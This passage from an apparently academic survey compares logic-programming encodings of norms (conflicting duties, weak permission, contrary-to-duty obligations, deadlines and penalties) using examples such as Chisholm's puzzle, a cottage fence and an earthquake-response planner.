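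A narrower repair stops cancelled rules from cancelling others, here with `ab(d3) :- promised, not ab(d2).` This restores the duty to phone and keeps the colonel's exception. It doesn't help in the ambulance case, because the strict rule blocks d1 without making it abnormal. It can also leave the program with no stable model. If a designer mistakenly ranks three rules in a circle and all their conditions hold, the repaired rules form an odd loop. In AOPL as it stands, the three rules cancel one another.

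### The order puzzle

Ranking is harder still when obeying one command brings another into force. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, gives the example of a guest who has received three commands, listed here from most to least important:

1. The guest's mother: if you drink anything, don't drive.
2. The guest's best friend: if you go to the party, do the driving.
3. An acquaintance: if you go to the party, have a drink with me.

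The guest goes to the party. Hansen thinks it is clear that the guest should drive and refuse the drink, which obeys the mother and the friend. This is known as the order puzzle, because it is surprisingly difficult to find a general procedure that gives this answer. Applied to the party, the procedures that Hansen discusses give three different recommendations:

| Procedure | Whose commands it keeps | Recommendation |
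|---|---|---|
| Ignore the conditions | mother, acquaintance | drink, don't drive |
| Consider only commands whose conditions hold | friend, acquaintance | drink and drive |
| Look for a set that reproduces itself | mother, acquaintance | drink, don't drive |
| Hansen's proposal | mother, friend | drive, don't drink |

Brewka's method, in the top row, goes down the list and keeps each command whose demand is compatible with the demands already kept. Hansen considers it very successful for commands without conditions. Here, however, it keeps "don't drive" even though the guest hasn't drunk anything, so it rejects the friend's command.

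If we consider only commands whose conditions hold, we start with the friend's and the acquaintance's. They are compatible, so the guest drinks and drives, which breaks the mother's command, the most important one. Hansen also examines two refinements that check for new commands as the guest obeys others. Neither helps, because the mother's command applies only once the guest drinks, and by then the procedure has already determined that the guest drives.

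Brewka and Eiter's fixpoint method guesses which commands the guest obeys and then checks the guess, as in stable model semantics. The check works out which commands would then be in force and applies Brewka's original method to them. The guess is accepted if the result is the same set of commands. The set containing the friend's and the acquaintance's commands fails, because the drink brings the mother's command into force. The set containing the mother's and the acquaintance's commands passes. But if the acquaintance had said nothing, the guest would have had to drive. The least important command therefore overrides a more important one, which Hansen finds hard to justify.

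Sometimes there is no fixpoint. Suppose a doctor tells someone to wear a scarf if they go out, friends ask them to go out without a scarf, and an aunt asks for a letter, in decreasing order of importance. If the person obeys the friends, the doctor's order applies and overrides the friends' request. Without that request, the person has no reason to go out, so the doctor's order no longer applies and the friends' request comes back. No set reproduces itself, so the person doesn't even have to write to the aunt, although nobody objects to the letter.

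Hansen's own proposal also goes down the list, but it keeps a command if the guest could avoid violating it and all the commands kept so far. To test this, we turn each command into an ordinary conditional, such as "if the guest drinks, the guest doesn't drive", and check that the conditionals are consistent with the facts. For the party, this works as follows:

1. The mother's command is consistent with going to the party, so we keep it.
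2. The friend's command requires the guest to drive. This is consistent with the mother's command as long as the guest doesn't drink, so we keep it too.
3. The acquaintance's command requires a drink. The guest would then have to drive and not drive, so we reject it.

We kept two commands, but only the friend's has a condition that holds, so the guest must drive. In the scarf example, the same procedure keeps the doctor's order, rejects the friends' request and keeps the aunt's request, so the person must write the letter.

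The conditionals only help to select the commands. Using them to derive duties as well would bring back a problem that Hansen illustrates with clothes. Suppose someone must wear their best suit if it doesn't rain and a raincoat if it does. The two conditionals then imply that if the suit is in the laundry, the person must wear a raincoat, even in sunshine.

If each command gets its own level, weak constraints give the same answer as Hansen's proposal, because the solver compares whole courses of action. Driving without drinking breaks only the acquaintance's command, while the other two recommendations each break a more important one. AOPL also makes the guest drive, but for the wrong reason. If the friend's rule is preferred to the acquaintance's, it cancels the acquaintance's at every party. It would still do so if the mother withdrew her command, even though the guest could then satisfy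 both rules, since the friend doesn't mind the guest having one drink.

### Permission when duties conflict

In all these examples, some ranking settles the conflict. Without a ranking, it can be unclear what the agent is permitted to do. Legal theorists distinguish two kinds of permission. An agent has strong permission if a norm explicitly permits the action, and weak permission if there is no obligation to the contrary. The operator P of standard deontic logic expresses weak permission.

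Defeasible deontic logic is a family of systems for rules with exceptions. An obligation follows if an applicable rule supports it and stronger rules defeat every applicable rule for the opposite. If two applicable rules conflict and neither is stronger, neither obligation follows. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines an action as weakly permitted if the logic proves that the obligation to do the opposite can't be derived. So if two conflicting duties cancel each other, the agent is weakly permitted to do either.

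Governatori (2024) proves in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* that several standard ways of interpreting rules do not give this result. His example is based on the Sea Watch 3, a ship run by a non-governmental organisation that was rescuing migrants in the Mediterranean in 2019. Maritime law requires a ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress, but the Italian government had banned the Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in part of the waters off Italy. In Governatori's version of the case, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area.

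Suppose the crew alerted the authorities but stayed. If the conflict between the two norms gives the ship a weak permission not to assist, and that permission is enough to trigger the last rule, staying was a violation. If the conflict gives no permission, the crew did nothing wrong. Governatori and Rotolo argue that some legal applications need the first reading, in which an unresolved conflict between norms has further consequences.

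To represent the conflict, Governatori lets each obligation hold unless the other does. He can't write them as two facts, because his programs include an integrity constraint against opposite obligations, and there would be no stable model. With `weak` for weak permission, the central rules are:

```
obl(assist)   :- not obl(-assist).
obl(-assist)  :- not obl(assist).
weak(assist)  :- not obl(-assist).
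weak(-assist) :- not obl(assist).
```

This program has two stable models. One contains `obl(assist)` and `weak(assist)`, and the other contains `obl(-assist)` and `weak(-assist)`. Under the sceptical reading, a conclusion must be in every stable model, so neither obligation holds. Neither weak permission holds either, although we might expect both to hold when neither obligation does.

The well-founded semantics gives a program a single model in which statements can be true, false or undefined. Here, each obligation depends on the failure of the other, so both can remain undefined, which leaves the weak permissions undefined too. Making `obl(assist)` false would make `obl(-assist)` true, which would favour one norm over the other for no reason. The well-founded model is the one with the fewest true statements, so nothing is true in it.

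Governatori gets the same result with formal argumentation, where arguments attack each other and a semantics determines which ones survive. The argument for each obligation attacks the argument for the other obligation and the one for the opposite weak permission. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded semantics (unrelated to groundedness in IMPACT), which is the most cautious, accepts none of them. The stable semantics for arguments again gives two outcomes with nothing in common.

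These results all arise because `not obl(assist)` means only that the obligation is missing from the stable model being considered. Weak permission is supposed to hold because the norms as a whole fail to establish the obligation, but no rule inside the program can check this, since it cannot compare the program's stable models. A designer could compute the stable models first and check which obligations they share, but the rule about keeping clear would then have to go into a second program.

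The theorem only covers programs that contain the first two rules above. In AOPL, a designer can avoid the theorem's result by making both duties defeasible and preferring each to the other. When the conditions of both hold, each rule cancels the other, because a rule in AOPL can cancel another even if it has been cancelled itself. Neither obligation arises, and if we add the two rules for weak permission, the only stable model contains both permissions. However, the designer has to discover the conflict first, whereas defeasible deontic logic blocks both duties automatically.

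In the real case, an Italian tribunal decided that maritime law prevailed over the government's decree, although scholars of maritime law disagreed about the right course of action. In AOPL, this decision would be a single preference for the duty to assist. The ship then has to help, and the rule about keeping clear doesn't apply.

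## How can a program express a duty that arises from a violation?

A contrary-to-duty obligation makes sense only if the duty the agent broke is still in force. A program therefore has to distinguish violations from exceptions, even though in both cases the agent does something that a norm usually forbids.

Two puzzles serve as tests. Roderick Chisholm published the older one in 1963:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
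2. It ought to be the case that he announces his visit if he goes.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to announce a visit.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Hatschka shows that standard deontic logic loses one of these properties under each of the usual translations. In the table, g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

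| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | O t and O ¬t both follow |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | sentence 3 follows from O g |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | sentence 2 follows from ¬g |

In the top row, sentences 1 and 2 give O t by axiom K, and sentences 3 and 4 give O ¬t. Together, these two obligations contradict axiom D.

The other puzzle, by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, is about a cottage:

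1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Hatschka and colleagues take the second sentence to apply only to owners who have broken the ban, so a fence by the sea can be any colour. Standard deontic logic can't express this. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban.

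One popular answer to Chisholm's puzzle relies on time, by saying that Jones has a duty to go until he fails to, and has a duty not to tell only after that. But Kowalski and Satoh point out in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (2018) that this doesn't help when nothing changes. For example, the owner of an illegal fence is breaking the ban for as long as the duty to have it white applies.

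### Why an exception needs a different encoding

In the weak-constraint method, which penalises the solver for leaving out a duty that the norms call for, the fence scenario looks like this:

```
:~ -F(fence), not sea. [1@2, fence]
:~ Do(fence), -O(white), not sea. [1@2, white]
act(fence).
act(white).
Do(fence) :- Do(white).
```

The condition `not sea` expresses the exception by switching a norm off. The contrary-to-duty obligation is a separate norm that `Do(fence)` activates. The constraint for this obligation also needs the exception, because otherwise a fence by the sea would have to be white too.

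The program in Hatschka's thesis lacks the last line, although the thesis has a similar rule for another puzzle. Without that line, one of the optimal models for an inland cottage has a white fence but no fence.

It may seem simpler to treat white paint as a second exception, so that the ban reads "no fence, unless it is white":

```
:~ -F(fence), not sea, not Do(white). [1@2, fence]
```

Suppose an inland owner has no fence yet and asks the solver what to do. The lowest penalties for each option are:

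| Option | Contrary-to-duty version | Exception version |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 0 at level 2, 1 at level 1 | 0 at level 2, 1 at level 1 |
| White fence | 1 at level 2, 1 at level 1 | 0 at level 2, 0 at level 1 |

With the contrary-to-duty version, the owner should have no fence. With the exception version, the only optimal model has a white fence, because the method adds a small penalty for every prohibition and a white fence makes the prohibition unnecessary. Without that penalty, a white fence and no fence would tie. Hatschka and colleagues say that painting the fence white is only the least the owner can do to set things right, and that having no fence would still be better.

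The contrary-to-duty version gives the right advice in each situation:

| Situation | Duties in the optimal models | Penalty at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence so far | F(fence) | 0 |
| Inland, with a fence | O(white) | 1 |
| By the sea, with a fence | none | 0 |

But in the middle row the ban has disappeared, because the method excludes any prohibition that the agent breaks. The same happens with Chisholm's sentences, where the optimal model contains F(tell), as it should, but not O(go). If we delete the fact that Jones doesn't go, the model contains O(go) and O(tell). The penalty of 1 shows that someone has broken a norm, but not which one.

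### An operator inside the program

*Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2023) keeps a violated duty in the model. Equilibrium logic extends stable models from rules to arbitrary logical formulas, and the deontic version, DELX, adds the operators O (obligatory) and F (forbidden). For each basic statement p, a model can contain p, O p and F p, or their strong negations. Permission is the strong negation of F p, so a program has to derive it like any other conclusion.

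F p still means the same as O ¬p. However, Cabalar (2022), in *Deontic ASP*, treats O p and F p as separate basic statements so that they can hold together in some cases. Axiom D would never allow this. DELX replaces it with a weaker condition: if a model contains both O p and F p, it must also contain p or ¬p. In ASP, one constraint is enough to express this:

```
:- O(X), F(X), not holds(X), not holds(-X).
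```

If a fence is both obligatory and forbidden, there are three possibilities:

| What the program derives | Does the constraint allow it? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fence | yes | the owner has broken the prohibition |
| There is no fence | yes | the owner has broken the obligation |
| Neither | no | the owner faces a dilemma |

Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, describe a system of that name which translates programs with deontic operators into ordinary ASP and passes them to the solver clingo. The fence scenario is one of their examples. In simplified notation, with P for an explicit permission, it reads:

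```
F(fence) :- not P(fence).
O(white) :- F(fence), fence.
P(fence) :- sea.
fence    :- white.
O(fence) :- O(white).
```

The ban holds by default, but an explicit permission blocks it. With the facts `sea.` and `fence.`, the output contains the permission and no duties. If the designer annotates the rules, the system can also output an explanation in English that a fence is permitted because the cottage is by the sea.

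If we delete `sea.`, the solver reasons as follows:

1. Nothing permits the fence, so F(fence) holds.
2. There is a fence, so the owner has broken the ban and O(white) holds.
3. A white fence is a fence, so O(fence) holds.

The model now contains both O(fence) and F(fence), which are inconsistent together in standard deontic logic. The weaker condition allows both because the fence is already there. The violated ban stays in the model, along with the duty that its violation triggered. The exception also appears only once, since the rule about white paint depends on the ban itself. To allow fences around sheep as well, a designer would add one rule here but would have to change both weak constraints in the other version.

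Chisholm's second sentence needs more care. DELX has a conditional obligation for such cases, which applies if its condition holds, or if the condition is obligatory and the agent hasn't violated that obligation. Written out as rules, the four sentences become:

```
O(go).
O(tell) :- go.
O(tell) :- O(go), not -go.
F(tell) :- -go.
-go.
```

The only stable model contains O(go), F(tell) and `-go`, which shows that Jones broke his duty to go and must not tell. Without the last line of the program, the model contains O(go) and O(tell). The third line needs the condition `not -go` because if O(tell) followed from O(go) alone, telling would be both obligatory and forbidden while it was still open whether Jones tells, and there would be no stable model.

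The system also distinguishes a broken duty from one that the agent may still have met. An obligation O p can have these statuses:

| Evidence | Status of O p |
|---|---|
| p | fulfilled, non-violated |
| -p | violated, non-fulfilled |
| neither | undetermined, non-violated, non-fulfilled |

If nobody has checked the colour of an illegal fence, the duty to have it white has the status "undetermined". A rule that fines owners for violating this duty would not apply yet, but a rule that sends an inspector could use the status "non-fulfilled".

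The weaker axiom D detects only some conflicts. It applies when O and F concern the same statement, so it doesn't detect that an agent can't be both at lunch and at the hospital. It also fails when the solver chooses the agent's actions. With the rule `fence | -fence.`, every model specifies whether there is a fence, so the constraint never applies, and the solver returns one model for each way of breaking a norm. That is reasonable for an agent that has to act anyway, but the designer gets no warning that the norms conflict. For statements that are still undecided, `deolingo` has a mode that turns the constraint into a weak constraint, so that the solver identifies the contradictory duty instead of reporting only that there is no solution.

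DELX also has trouble with obligations that leave a choice. In standard deontic logic, O(p ∨ q) can be true because some acceptable worlds contain p and others contain q. DELX has only one world for obligations, so O(p ∨ q) means the same as O p ∨ O q. Suppose a driver must fit winter or all-season tyres and has fitted only all-season ones. The program then has two stable models, and in one of them the driver has violated a duty to fit winter tyres.

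Prohibitions on combinations of actions have the same problem. "Don't drink and drive" becomes "don't drink, or don't drive", so someone who drinks and walks home has broken a rule in one of the two models. A paper at the logic programming conference LPNMR (2026) introduces a successor, MDEL, to avoid both problems. MDEL gives the same results as DELX when O and F apply only to basic statements and their strong negations, as in the two programs above.

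### A constraint that conditions can switch off

Gupta and colleagues think that the solution should be simple, since people deal with such cases easily. They write an obligation as the constraint `:- not p.`, without any deontic operators. To let a condition c switch it off, they turn the constraint into an odd loop:

```
c :- not p, not c.
```

If another rule or a fact establishes c, this rule has no effect. Otherwise, p has to hold.

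In Chisholm's puzzle, the condition that switches off Jones's duty is that he doesn't go:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

Constraints can't produce anything, so the solver also has to guess whether Jones tells. It then accepts only the model {-go, -tell}, which is the right behaviour. But this model contains no duties, so it doesn't show that Jones ought to have gone.

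A more serious problem appears if we delete the last line and let the solver guess whether Jones goes. Gupta and colleagues report that it then accepts two models, {go, tell} and {-go, -tell}. Nothing favours the first, even though Jones has a duty to go. Because the duty no longer applies if Jones doesn't go, the first rule only requires that he either goes or doesn't. If we write the ban on fences in the same way, an inland owner may choose freely between no fence and a white one, as if white fences were exempt from the ban.

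The method works better when the condition is something other than the violation itself. In the main example, Jones has borrowed Smith's car and must return it. If he returns it, he must do so by noon and with about the same battery charge, unless the car needs a new battery anyway. In simplified form, the program has one odd loop for each duty and one rule for each excuse:

```
fail_return  :- borrowed, not returned, not fail_return.
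fail_noon    :- returned, not by_noon, not fail_noon.
fail_battery :- returned, not charged, not needs_battery,
                not fail_battery.
fail_return  :- borrowed, wrecked.
fail_noon    :- borrowed, sick.
fail_battery :- borrowed, broke.
```

Two further rules state that someone who fails to return the car at all also fails the other two duties. The duties about noon and the battery specify how Jones should fulfil his main duty, so they are not contrary-to-duty obligations. The rule about white paint is one, because it applies to someone who has broken a duty.

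Gupta and colleagues use eight stories to test a version of this program that includes times and battery levels. The first four rows below come from their tests, and the last two follow from their rules. In each story, Jones borrows the car at hour 0 with a battery level of 200, and a drop of less than 5% is acceptable.

| Story | Result |
|---|---|
| Returned at 5, battery at 200 | no failures |
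| Sick at 8, returned at 14, battery at 195 | `fail_noon` |
| Broke, returned at 10, battery at 150 | `fail_battery` |
| Wrecked at 4 | all three failures |
| Returned at 14 without an excuse, battery at 200 | no stable model |
| Sick at 8, returned at 10, battery at 200 | `fail_noon` |

The last two rows show that a failure statement means Jones has an excuse, not that he has violated a duty. If he oversleeps and returns the car at 14, no rule excuses him, so the program has no stable model and can't derive that he should apologise. If he is sick but still returns the car on time, the program derives `fail_noon` although he has met his duty. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar case in which Jones is broke but the car needs a new battery, so he has no duty to charge it. Failure statements are enough for checking whether someone's conduct was acceptable, and they let a designer add excuses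 without changing the duties, but they aren't enough for deciding what someone without an excuse should do next.

### A goal with a worse alternative

Kowalski and Satoh treat an obligation as a goal that an agent should satisfy in the best way it can. Their framework, based on abductive logic programming, has four parts:

- P, a logic program without negation that contains the agent's beliefs;
- G, a set of goals, which are logical sentences that must be true;
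- A, a set of assumptions the agent can add, such as its own actions;
- <, an ordering that specifies which models are better than others.

The agent chooses assumptions from A so that the least model of P and those assumptions makes all the goals true, and no other choice gives a better model. O p holds if p is true in all the best models. This is a version of the "all" approach to conflicting duties.

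Goals are strict, so a duty that people can break needs an explicit alternative. For example, the goal is "anyone who keeps a library book past its return date is liable to a fine" rather than "nobody keeps a library book past its return date". In general, the goal is p ∨ s, where p is fulfilment of the duty and s is a sanction or some other result worse than p.

Kowalski and Satoh first try to represent Chisholm's puzzle without sanctions. The goals are go → tell and ¬go → ¬tell. Jones can choose whether to go and whether to tell, and models in which he goes are better. Of the four combinations, only { } and {go, tell} satisfy the goals. The second is better, so O(go) and O(tell) hold. To represent that Jones doesn't go, they remove `go` from the available assumptions. Only { } then satisfies the goals, which gives O(¬tell) but also replaces O(go) with O(¬go).

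Kowalski and Satoh accept such results. They argue that the important question is which goals the agent can satisfy, not which sentences starting with O follow. If something is true in every available model, the agent doesn't need to bring it about. But accepting these results removes much of the meaning of O, since a statement like O(¬go) may describe either a real duty or a fact that nobody can change.

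Their second version adds a separate sanction to each norm:

- go ∨ s1
- go → (tell ∨ s2)
- ¬go → (¬tell ∨ s3)

Models with fewer sanctions are better. If Jones can go, the best model is {go, tell}, as before. If he doesn't go, the best model is {s1}. He still has a "duty" not to go, but s1 now shows which norm he has broken.

They don't discuss the fence scenario, but the same method handles it. The agent believes that a white fence is a fence, and there are two goals:

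- ¬fence ∨ sea ∨ s1
- (fence ∧ ¬sea) → (white ∨ s2)

If an inland cottage already has a fence, the best model is {fence, white, s1}, so the fence must be white and s1 records the broken ban. If the cottage is by the sea, the owner faces no sanction and can choose any colour. If an inland cottage has no fence yet, the best model is empty, so the owner should not put one up.

Hatschka and colleagues object that the preferences between models depend heavily on auxiliary symbols such as s1, which require care, and that there is no systematic way to define the preferences. Care is needed, for example, when choosing sanctions for the two norms about the fence. If both use the same sanction s, an inland fence makes s true, which also satisfies the second goal whatever the fence's colour. The models {fence, s} and {fence, white, s} then tie, so the contrary-to-duty obligation to have a white fence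 disappears, even though each norm looks correct by itself.

The preferences vary from one example to the next. In one version of Chisholm's puzzle they depend on whether Jones goes, and in the other on the number of sanctions. Kowalski and Satoh deliberately leave the choice of preferences open. They compare the problem to colouring a map, where the rules determine which colourings are valid and a separate criterion, such as using few colours, determines which is best. This separation lets an agent with little time stop at the best solution it has found so far, but it gives a designer with fifty norms no method for ordering the models.

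The missing method is easy to supply, because Hatschka and colleagues' procedure for assigning levels to norms can assign them to sanctions instead. Jones's first duty then takes two lines:

```
:- not go, not s1.
:~ s1. [1@2, s1]
```

The constraint requires Jones to go or incur the sanction, and the weak constraint penalizes any model in which he incurs it. The auxiliary symbols are a reason for caution, but they also solve a problem in Hatschka and colleagues' own method, since s1 in the model shows which duty Jones has broken.

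### A fence that isn't white

The four approaches differ most when an agent breaks the contrary-to-duty obligation as well. Suppose there is a red fence around an inland cottage, and for now the owner can change neither the fence nor its colour:

| Approach | Output | Can further rules refer to the broken duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak constraints | no duties, and a penalty of 2 at level 2 | no |
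| `deolingo` | F(fence), O(fence) and O(white) | yes |
| Constraints | no stable model | no |
| Goals with sanctions | {fence, s1, s2} | yes, through s1 and s2 |

With weak constraints, the model contains no duties, just as for a red fence by the sea, and only the penalty differs. With constraints, no condition excuses the colour, so the solver rejects the case. A designer could make the colour another condition that switches the constraint off, but then a red fence would be as acceptable as a white one.

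Now suppose the local council requires owners to take down a fence that is both illegal and the wrong colour. In `deolingo`, this takes one more rule:

```
O(remove) :- F(fence), fence, O(white), -white.
```

With sanctions, the condition would be that s1 and s2 both hold. With weak constraints, the designer would have to repeat the facts behind both violations, including that the cottage is not by the sea. If the council also sets a deadline, the program needs a way to represent time. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, by Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, adds one to DELX.

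## How does an agent choose a plan under deadlines and penalties?

A council that orders an owner to take down a fence normally sets a date. An owner whose fence is still standing before that date hasn't broken the duty, so a program can't tell from the present state alone whether there is a violation. An agent with deadlines also has to decide how to fit its actions into the time it has, and it may be able to meet any one of its deadlines but not all of them.

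### What a deadline adds

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe a norm by an action that triggers it, an action that it requires or forbids, a deadline and a cost for violating it. Their example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake under two norms:

- Once the agent has detected poison in the water, it must stop the water supply within 2 time units. A violation costs 10.
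- Once it has detected shocks, it must not build a shelter for 3 time units. A violation costs 5.

Suppose the agent starts testing the water at time 5 and finds poison at time 6. The obligation is active from then on, and its deadline is 8. The agent fulfils it by starting to stop the water at time 6 or 7, while time 8 is too late. A prohibition has the same kind of window, but with the opposite results:

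| | The agent acts before the deadline | The deadline arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | fulfilled | violated |
| Prohibition | violated | complied with, and lapses |

In ASP, an active norm is a statement that the program carries from one time step to the next until something ends it. In simplified form, the rules for the water supply are:

```
active(stop, T+2, T)  :- poison_found(T).
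fulfilled(stop, D, T) :- active(stop, D, T), starts(stop, T), T < D.
violated(stop, D)     :- active(stop, D, D).
active(stop, D, T+1)  :- active(stop, D, T), T < D,
                         not fulfilled(stop, D, T).
```

Each detection opens a new window, so an agent that detects shocks twice is under two bans, each with its own cost.

Because actions take time, the designer also has to decide whether the agent must only start before the deadline or must finish as well. For a duty to block the main road after an earthquake, Shams and colleagues require both, since a half-blocked road is no use. The same reading makes a prohibition lenient, because an agent that starts blocking the road just before the ban ends and finishes just after has complied.

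A norm whose deadline lies beyond the end of the plan is neither fulfilled nor violated. Shams and colleagues assume this never happens. Without that assumption, an agent could avoid a violation by choosing a plan that ends before the deadline.

### Duties that last

An agent can meet some obligations with a single act, such as stopping the water, while others, such as staying in quarantine, can be met one day and broken the next. Soldà and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of timed obligation. A punctual obligation requires something at once, a maintenance obligation requires it continuously until a deadline, and an achievement obligation requires it at least once before a deadline.

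Their logic, DeoTEL, combines DELX, which keeps broken duties in the model, with a temporal version of stable models. They test it on a pandemic version of Chisholm's puzzle:

1. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative.
2. Someone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before they test negative.
3. While someone is breaking quarantine, they must not report that they are in quarantine.

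Quarantine is a maintenance obligation and reporting is an achievement obligation. DeoTEL expresses both with repeaters. At every time step, a repeater derives its content and carries over to the next step, unless a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it. The repeater for quarantine contains O(quarantine) and stops at the negative test. The repeater for reporting contains the rule that O(report) holds if the person reports or tests negative, and it stops as soon as either happens.

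Suppose someone tests positive in quarantine, leaves the next day and never gets round to reporting:

| Day | Event | Norms in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tests positive, in quarantine | O(quarantine), fulfilled |
| 2 | leaves quarantine | O(quarantine), violated; F(report) |
| 3 | tests negative, still out | O(quarantine), violated; F(report); O(report) |

The obligation to report, O(report), appears only on day 3, when it becomes clear whether the person has met the duty, so the program counts one violation rather than one for each day of delay. On that day, reporting is both obligatory and forbidden, so the person breaks a norm whether or not they report. DELX's weakened axiom D allows this conflict if the program specifies whether the person reports.

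Soldà and colleagues want to count fulfilments and violations, and repeaters keep duties that nobody stated out of that count. If O applied to a whole statement about time, such as "pay by January", a single payment would fulfil any number of such duties, because paying by January implies paying by February, by March and so on.

Repeaters can also express timed permissions, such as the right to return a product once before a certain date. Other rules can cancel repeaters. In the example, the end of the lockdown cancels the quarantine and reporting duties. As written, however, the norms conflict if someone tests positive on the day the lockdown ends, because one rule derives the repeater and another derives its strong negation. The program then has no stable model, so the designer needs to add an exception.

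Because DeoTEL is so expressive, deciding whether a set of its norms has a model can take an exponential amount of memory (the problem is EXPSPACE-complete). Soldà and colleagues identify a smaller fragment that needs only polynomial memory and is enough for ordinary planning problems with norms. They give translations into existing tools but had not yet built an implementation. DeoTEL also has no penalties or priorities, so an agent can't use it to decide which deadline to miss.

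### Scheduling by importance

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) addresses how an agent chooses a plan under deadlines and penalties, using a programming language called N-2APL. An N-2APL agent has goals and a library of ready-made plans, each with a known duration. An organisation sends it obligations, each with a deadline and a sanction. For example, a conference may require a reviewer to return a review before a certain date or be blacklisted.

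The agent adopts the obligation as another goal, as important as avoiding the sanction. It can then weigh an obligation, such as writing a review, against a goal of its own, such as dealing with a family emergency. A "social" agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals. A "selfish" agent does the reverse and may incur every available sanction.

Some plans need the agent's full attention, such as reviewing a paper. Others can run in parallel, such as eating a sandwich on a train. The agent builds its schedule as follows:

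1. Go through the plans from most to least important.
2. Reject a plan if it would break a prohibition that is more important than the plan.
3. If the plan can run alongside others, start it now, provided it can finish by its deadline.
4. If it needs full attention, insert it into a queue ordered by deadline. Keep it only if it and everything already in the queue would still finish on time.

Here is an example with four tasks that need full attention, in decreasing order of importance. The times are hours from now.

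| Task | Takes | Deadline | Queue to check | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 3 | 3 | emergency 0–3 | yes |
| Conference review | 4 | 8 | emergency 0–3, conference 3–7 | yes |
| Workshop review A | 2 | 5 | emergency 0–3, A 3–5, conference 5–9 | no |
| Workshop review B | 2 | 10 | emergency 0–3, conference 3–7, B 7–9 | yes |

If the agent kept workshop review A in its queue, it would finish the conference review an hour late, so it drops A and accepts the sanction. It would drop even ten workshop reviews if they stood in the way of the conference review. In N-2APL, as with levels in weak constraints, no number of lower-priority duties can outweigh a higher-priority one.

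Alechina and colleagues prove that this procedure is rational in a limited sense. A perfectly rational agent would choose an optimal set of plans, with as many of the most important ones as possible, but finding such a set is NP-complete. They therefore require only that the agent omit a plan if it can't meet its deadline even by itself, doesn't fit with chosen plans that are at least as important, or breaks a prohibition that is at least as important. The procedure always finds a set that meets this standard, in time that grows with the square of the number of plans.

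Alechina and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally important plans that conflict in the same way as the three requests. Choosing just the first plan counts as rational, even though the optimal choice is the other two together. The guarantee is therefore no stronger than the one for IMPACT's weak status sets.

The definition requires reasons for excluding plans but not for including them, so a set can count as rational even if it contains a plan that breaks the most serious prohibition. Step 2 of the procedure stops the agent from adopting such a plan, but the theorem alone does not rule it out.

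Prohibitions in N-2APL never lapse. Alechina and colleagues deliberately gave them no deadlines, and they prove that adding deadlines would make the scheduling problem intractable. A ban that lapses, such as the 3-time-unit ban on building a shelter, gives a plan an earliest starting time as well as a latest finishing time, and scheduling tasks with both is NP-complete.

### Weighing goals against violations

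Shams and colleagues accept the harder problem and leave it to an ASP solver. Their agent has no library of plans. The program guesses when the agent starts each action, and it rejects any sequence in which an action's preconditions fail, conflicting actions overlap or the agent achieves no goal. Every remaining plan gets a score:

utility = total value of the goals achieved − total cost of the norms violated

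In the earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a camp for survivors is worth 18. Shams and colleagues compare three plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital | none | 25 |
| 2 | hospital and camp | ban on building, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The third plan is possible because the ban on building ends at time 4, before the agent can start building. The agent must first detect shocks, which takes 1 time unit, then evacuate the area, which takes 5, and secure it, which takes 3, so it can start building at time 9. In the second plan, the agent detects shocks again shortly before it builds, which puts it under new bans.

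If the third plan were unavailable, the agent would choose the second and break the ban twice, because the camp is worth 18 and the penalties total only 10. The first two plans would tie if the penalty were 9 per violation, and above that the agent would give up the camp.

The example also shows a weakness in norms that depend on what the agent detects. Both norms apply only after the agent has looked for a danger, so it can avoid them by not looking. An agent that never tests the water doesn't have to cut off the hospital's supply, and skipping the test doesn't lower its score. The designer can prevent this by making the test obligatory.

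The program also adds up the values of the achieved goals without recording which goal each value belongs to. If two goals were each worth 25, the solver would count only one of them, as it does with identical weak constraints. The example avoids this problem because its two goals have different values.

### Safe, normal and risky agents

Putting goals and norms into one sum requires a number for each of them. Planners based on the policy language AOPL began with something simpler. *APIA* (2021), an agent architecture by Meyer and Inclezan, used AOPL to check whether an agent's actions comply with a policy. Harders and Inclezan (2023), in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, then defined three behaviour modes, which differ in how the agent ranks its plans:

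| Mode | First criterion | Second criterion | Can it break rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | highest share of explicitly permitted actions | shortest plan | no |
| Normal | shortest plan | highest share of explicitly permitted actions | no |
| Risky | shortest plan | none | yes |

An agent in Safe mode takes a longer route to avoid actions that no rule mentions, while an agent in Normal mode doesn't.

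Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let a human controller change the mode while the agent is working. In their example, a mining robot must collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, from a grid of nine locations. They add a rule that the Safe robot may enter only low-risk locations, while the Normal robot may also enter medium-risk ones. The Safe robot needs 14 steps and the Normal robot 12, while the Risky robot ignores the order and needs 7. A robot that starts as Safe, becomes Normal after collecting the gold and then Risky after collecting the silver needs 10 steps.

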